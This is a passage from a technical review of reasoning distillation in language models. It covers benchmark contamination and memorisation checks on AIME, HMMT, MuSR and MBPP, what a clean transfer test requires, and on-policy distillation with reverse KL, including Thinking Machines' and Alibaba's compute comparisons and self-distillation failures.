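Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. They conclude that the gain in their study was shallow mainly because scores on TrueDetective and ARC-Challenge stayed flat, although they acknowledge that both are poor controls. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect training on logic puzzles to help with those.

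HumanEval was a better control because it tests the same skill as MBPP at a level the student could manage. Training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. HumanEval was the only suitable control, and this result suggests real transfer. Training on exact copies lowered the HumanEval score by 6 points, so the variety of wordings and solutions in the semantic duplicates may have mattered.

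The researchers also trained students on non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were most similar to those of the test items. This barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP, and it lowered the ZebraLogic score from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that the gains come from duplicates rather than from texts on similar topics. This makes sense because a text about a murder gives no practice in working out which of two suspects did it. For MuSR, even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none of them posed a comparable puzzle.

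This comparison rules out topic as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from duplicates or from ordinary practice on the same kind of puzzle. The student improved just as much on the unseen half of MuSR, whose mysteries had no duplicates in the training data, so it can't have relied on remembered solutions. It probably learned how to weigh motive, means and opportunity in stories built this way. The quality of the traces mattered too. In a shorter run with exact copies, the student reached 87.1% with traces from Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, and 82.5% with traces from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%.

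Whether such learning is legitimate depends on what the score is meant to show. A developer who needs a model for one kind of task has good reason to train on that kind of task, but the same gain would be misleading as evidence of better reasoning in general. In 63% of the duplicate pairs from CodeForces, the two problems look different and share only an algorithm. Learning an algorithm from one problem and recognising that it fits another is a large part of what programming contests test. Only 15% of the pairs are nearly word-for-word restatements, for which memorisation is a much greater concern.

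### Mathematics tests in the student's memory

Overlap can also come from the student's pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows each model's success rate in percent. All five have served as students in distillation experiments.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
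|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some models memorized the answers to test problems as well as the wording. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 when given the full problems and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of each, so most of its score didn't depend on having the whole problem. On AIME 2025, the same truncation reduced its score from 6.9% to zero.

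Memorisation can make a measured gain look too small or too large. A student that already recalls the test answers scores too high before training, so its gain looks too small. Training can also make the student better at retrieving answers it had stored but rarely used, which inflates the gain.

Wu and colleagues found signs of the second effect in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 even when they assigned rewards at random, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't. They then generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers, fractions and powers. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. They concluded that random rewards had mostly brought out memorised answers.

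Format explains some of the gain on MATH500. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its standard chat template and 72.2% without it, so a model that only learned to handle the template would seem to gain about 20 points. A distillation study that tests its student with an unsuitable template before training could overstate the improvement in reasoning for the same reason. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways other than being new, so comparing results on the two doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

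### Contests held after the models were built

The best evidence against memorisation comes from new exams. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek-R1 write one trace for each. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on these traces, including those with wrong answers, for five passes. AIME 2025 and the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT) took place in February 2025, after both models had been released.

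| Test | Average before | Average after | Coverage@8 before | Coverage@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 46.9 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 74.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 10.0 | 65.0 |

The student gained 44 points on AIME 2024 and 42 on the newer exam, so memorised AIME 2024 problems can't account for much of the gain. It also gained 33 points on HMMT, which is a better control than those in the MuSR and ZebraLogic experiments because it tests similar mathematics in a different competition. Close resemblance between training and test problems is also unlikely to explain gains this large, since choosing similar training problems raised scores on hard AIME problems by only about 5 points in Sun and colleagues' work.

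Not every training method produces gains that carry over to a newer exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, which its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. It scored 10 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 but slightly lower on AIME 2025.

A lower score on a newer exam doesn't prove that a model had memorised the older one, because the exams also vary in difficulty. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this by assuming that a model should match the same percentile of human contestants in both years. By that measure, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a teacher in several distillation experiments, scored about 40 points too high. The excess was much smaller on HMMT. The correction is rough, however, because people and models often find different questions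 hard, as Kordi and colleagues showed.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before any further training, scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026. If memorisation alone explained the drop in 2025, the score should have stayed low in 2026. Each exam has 30 questions, so much of this variation could be chance.

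Unfinished answers also make it harder to tell how much overlap contributes to a score. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model whose training data ended in July 2024. It scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The paper attributes the drop to the model finishing its reasoning less often, because every answer it finished on AIME 2025 was correct. That doesn't rule out memory, since a model may finish sooner when it recognises a problem.

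Even a new exam can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT problem already online. A question on the website Quora, for example, asked for which bases *b* the number *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which matches the first AIME problem that year. The solution takes one line,

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$$

so *b* + 7 must divide 56. The matching problems were mostly easy ones, and Balunovic and colleagues don't think they affected the overall results.

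### What a clean transfer test requires

The test has to be newer than the student's pretraining data, the teacher and the distillation data. MathArena's current list, in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), includes AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. A group that distils a teacher released in late 2026 can't assume that either exam is new to the teacher and would do better to wait for the 2027 contests. The developers also can't use the test to choose their data or decide when to stop training.

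Searching the training data for duplicates of test questions requires embeddings, a judge and a manual check of a sample. Removing the duplicated questions from the test can leave very few from some years. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed 55 that overlapped with its training or validation data. Of the 80 that remained, only two were from 2022 and four from 2023.

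Researchers should test the student before training, using a template that suits it and the same limit on answer length as after training. They should also give it a second test of the same skill in another format, on which it starts well above chance and well below the maximum. To find out whether duplicates of test questions matter, they could train another copy of the student on the same number of new problems of the same kind, none of which duplicate test questions. If both copies improve equally, the gain comes from practice.

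Finally, the test needs enough problems, since repeated attempts can't replace them, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out. If the change in success rate varies between problems with a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the average gain over *n* problems is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If *s* is 30 points and the test has 60 problems from AIME and HMMT, the standard error is 3.9 points, and a gain has to exceed about 8 points to be significant. A test of that size is large enough to detect a gain like the one Hu and colleagues measured. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take almost 400 problems, or about thirteen years of AIME exams, so researchers would have to pool many recent contests or generate new problems with a program.

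## Letting the teacher grade the student's own attempts

A student that trains on a teacher's traces never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines published in October 2025, explains that if the student makes an early error that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a point unlike anything in its training data. Further errors then take it further away. Training on the teacher's text is like learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

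Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student trains on its own attempts. But the usual feedback is only whether the final answer was right, which doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having the teacher grade every token the student writes.

### How the grading works

Thinking Machines used this procedure:

1. The student writes several attempts at a problem.
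2. The teacher processes each attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass over the text.
3. A program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. The result is the token's penalty.
4. Training makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely. The updated student then writes new attempts.

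The procedure doesn't require a known answer. Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, the penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_v P_S(v)\,\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

Here *v* runs over the possible next tokens, and *P<sub>S</sub>* and *P<sub>T</sub>* are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to *v* after the same preceding text. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

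Suppose a student is working on the earlier problem of counting the numbers below 1,000 divisible by 7 but not by 5. It has reached 142 and must now subtract something. To keep the example small, treat 28 (correct) and 199 (wrong) as single tokens and the only two options. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives 99% to 28 and 1% to 199. If the student writes 199, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.91. If it writes 28, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.68, which acts as a small reward. The reverse KL divergence is the average:

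$$0.5 \times 3.91 + 0.5 \times (-0.68) \approx 1.61$$

In SFT, the teacher's trace would almost certainly contain 28 at this point, and the loss would be −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Reducing the average SFT loss over many traces is equivalent to reducing the forward KL divergence, which swaps *P<sub>S</sub>* and *P<sub>T</sub>* in the formula and here equals 0.64. If the student had the 99% and 1% probabilities and the teacher had 50% for each, the forward and reverse KL values would be swapped. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student most heavily for often writing what the teacher almost never would, and forward KL for rarely writing something the teacher often writes.

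The two methods also differ in the text that comes before each graded token. For example, a student that has written 199 ends up with a count of −57. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades what the student writes next, including whether it rejects the negative count as impossible. SFT covers this situation only if one of the teacher's traces contains the same mistake.

Grading one token at a time has drawbacks. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalise the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from what came before. The teacher's choice of next token also isn't always better than the student's. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) had a third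 model judge the next tokens proposed by a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. It rated the student's token at least as good as the teacher's 28.8% of the time, though the judge was itself a small model.

Reverse KL also does little to teach reasoning steps the student never writes, because the teacher grades only the tokens in the student's attempts. Developers therefore usually start with SFT on the teacher's text, then switch to on-policy distillation.

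### From 60% to 70% on AIME 2024

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts data, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared ways of raising the score further. On-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 updates, using 77,000 problems with four attempts at each.

They didn't run the SFT alternative. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 examples, the score had risen by about the same amount with each doubling of the data. Extending that trend, they estimated that SFT would need about 2 million examples in total to reach 70%.

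On this basis, they calculated that on-policy distillation needs 30 times less computation than SFT if the teacher has to write the additional SFT traces, and 9 times less if those traces already exist. They also estimated an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, since GPUs can grade many tokens in parallel. All three figures leave out the first 400,000 examples, which both routes need. When those examples and the teacher's writing are counted, the published numbers imply that the on-policy route needs a little under a quarter as much computation as SFT.

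The projection may also overstate how much data SFT needs. Guha and colleagues' OpenThinker3-7B reached 69% with 1.2 million examples, although it started from an older Qwen model. If 1.2 million were enough here too, SFT would need 800,000 additional examples instead of 1.6 million, which would halve the estimated savings.

The teacher in the main run was Qwen3-8B, the finished model that Alibaba had built from the same base model, so the student was catching up with a fully trained model of its own size rather than a larger one. Thinking Machines based its compute estimates on Qwen3-32B but used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better. The improvement from 60% to 70% amounts to only three AIME problems.

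A comparison in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) inspired the experiment. The comparison is firmer evidence because Alibaba measured both methods. Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on text from larger Qwen3 models, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only math and programming problems. Scores are in percent.

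| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on all four tests, with a tenth of the GPU hours. It scored about 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 10 points higher on AIME 2025, so the advantage doesn't depend on one set of 30 questions. However, the GPU hours don't include those used to create the teacher, and Alibaba had used reinforcement learning to train its large models.

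In a smaller experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in under 10 updates. The researchers suggest that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy quickly.

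### Why the gain shrank in larger students

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that matching a teacher's probabilities helped small students most and larger ones little or not at all. They trained four Qwen3 models on correct solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, each with a somewhat larger Qwen3 model as its teacher. They then tested the students on 581 much harder problems from OlympiadBench. In a separate experiment, they trained on 120 short Python tasks and tested on HumanEval.

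| Student | Teacher | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after | Change | HumanEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 21.17 | 25.47 | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 36.83 | 39.41 | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4B | 8B | 48.02 | 48.02 | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8B | 14B | 49.91 | 48.88 | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The 0.6B student's gain on OlympiadBench is 25 problems, and the 8B student's loss is 6. Each score comes from a single training run, so the loss could easily be noise. The HumanEval gains range from one problem to six.

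Li and colleagues think larger students had less to gain because they could already follow the solutions. They gave each student the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and checked whether it could finish. The 0.6B model succeeded 71% of the time, the 1.7B model 85% and the 4B model 92%. Most of the improvement came from solutions on which the smallest model had done poorly. Some of that is expected, because the researchers had picked those solutions for that reason, and another model would probably have done better on some of them.

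These results seem to conflict with *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, in which larger students gained more, but the experiments were very different. That paper trained base models on long traces for competition-style problems, which the smallest student couldn't learn from. Li and colleagues used short solutions to easy problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 4B and 8B base models already solve 88% and 90% of GSM8K, compared with 60% for the 0.6B model, so the larger students had much less left to learn from such data than the smallest did.

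The training method also changed with size. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, but they updated all the weights of the two smaller students and only LoRA's added weights for the 4B and 8B students. The gain on OlympiadBench disappeared where the method changed, so student size may not be the cause. Li and colleagues describe the students only as dense Qwen3 models, so it is unclear whether these were base models or had already been through Alibaba's later training.

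*Beyond Imitation* uses reverse KL, but it doesn't test on-policy distillation either, because its students trained on fixed solutions rather than their own text. Larger students can gain a lot when they train on text they wrote themselves, as Alibaba's 8B model did. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) likewise reports substantial gains for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off, where both start from much lower scores.

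### When the teacher is a copy of the student

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* examines a variant that needs no stronger model. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, and its only advantage is a prompt that also contains a solution to the problem. The table shows the settings where scores fell most and one milder case for comparison. Scores are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and the February 2025 HMMT.

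| Student and setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT | 34.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT and reinforcement learning | 33.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, reverse KL | 62.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, forward KL | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| Three Qwen3 models with long reasoning on, teacher's off | 53.5 | 36.6 |

In the first case, the share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%, and the average answer length more than doubled to 32,900 tokens. The student had mostly stopped producing a usable final answer, so its score is a poor measure of how much mathematical ability it had lost.

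The content of the solution in the teacher's prompt had little effect on the results. Across five models, the average score was 48.6% with the right solution and 48.5% with a solution to an unrelated problem. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% when the teacher's prompt contained the correct answer and 42.2% when it contained a wrong one. The extra text seems to have changed how the teacher wrote more than it supplied useful mathematics.

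Some models improved, including Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 4.1 points when it trained on only the first 256 tokens of each attempt. The method also takes very little compute, using 0.7 to 2.2 GPU hours for 50 updates on mathematics, compared with 114 to 280 for reinforcement learning. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) also reports losses in five reasoning models, with accuracy falling by up to 17% in relative terms.

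These failures aren't evidence against on-policy distillation from a stronger model, and using a copy of the student as the teacher doesn't always cause harm. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents mixed with chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with no solutions in the prompt. The score recovered to 83%, and the student kept what it had learned from the documents.

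### Whether the gains reach harder tests

For the most part, these experiments show that on-policy distillation takes less compute to reach scores that SFT can also reach. DeepSeek later trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on fixed traces, and Thinking Machines lists its AIME 2024 score as 86%, higher than either on-policy student's. Alibaba's experiment shows transfer to another subject, since the GPQA-Diamond score rose 7.7 points without any science problems in that stage of training, but reinforcement learning produced most of the same gain. Alibaba also argues that on-policy distillation extended what the student could solve, because coverage@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, a gain of one problem on each exam.

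*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), a controlled study, offers better evidence on harder problems. It varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text separately from the direction of KL. The researchers distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles. On new problems of the same kinds, the best average was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's. Forward KL worked about equally well with either, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% depending on the settings. On harder versions of Countdown, though, students trained on their own text did better with both kinds of KL. This advantage didn't reliably last after further training with reinforcement learning.

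Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, measured how much of a teacher's improvement on harder problems reaches the student. They pretrained a very small model on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then created a teacher from it through reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. A copy of the original model learned from this teacher on the same 11-to-14-operation problems. They calculated the share of the teacher's gain that the student received:

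$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{start}}{\text{teacher} - \text{start}}$$

The share was 93% to 96% on problems with 11 to 14 operations and 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on. Most of the improvement on the harder problems therefore carried over, but a smaller share than on familiar ones.

With full-sized models, the benefit didn't carry over to harder tests. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets, including GSM8K. The students reached 99.3% of the teacher's average score on GSM8K and MATH500, but on AMC 2023 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams they scored 3 points lower than before training. Those three tests together have only about 100 questions, so the loss may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain.

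The student's history probably explains much of this result. Alibaba had already used on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or a larger model to build its small Qwen3 models, so another round from Qwen3-32B could improve them little. Thinking Machines' students started from a base model and had far more room to improve. In one run, a base model came close to its teacher's AIME 2024 score after training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem. The teacher was a version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning.

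*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also found that the choice of training problems mattered little. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, presumably because the student learns how the teacher reasons rather than the answers to particular problems. Gains carried over to other subjects mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model. A stronger teacher that came from a different model sometimes transferred less than a weaker one that came from the same model as the student.

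Wang and colleagues found that the range of problems in the training data affects how well the student keeps its existing abilities. When they improved the teacher and widened that range, the student's scores on harder tests no longer fell.
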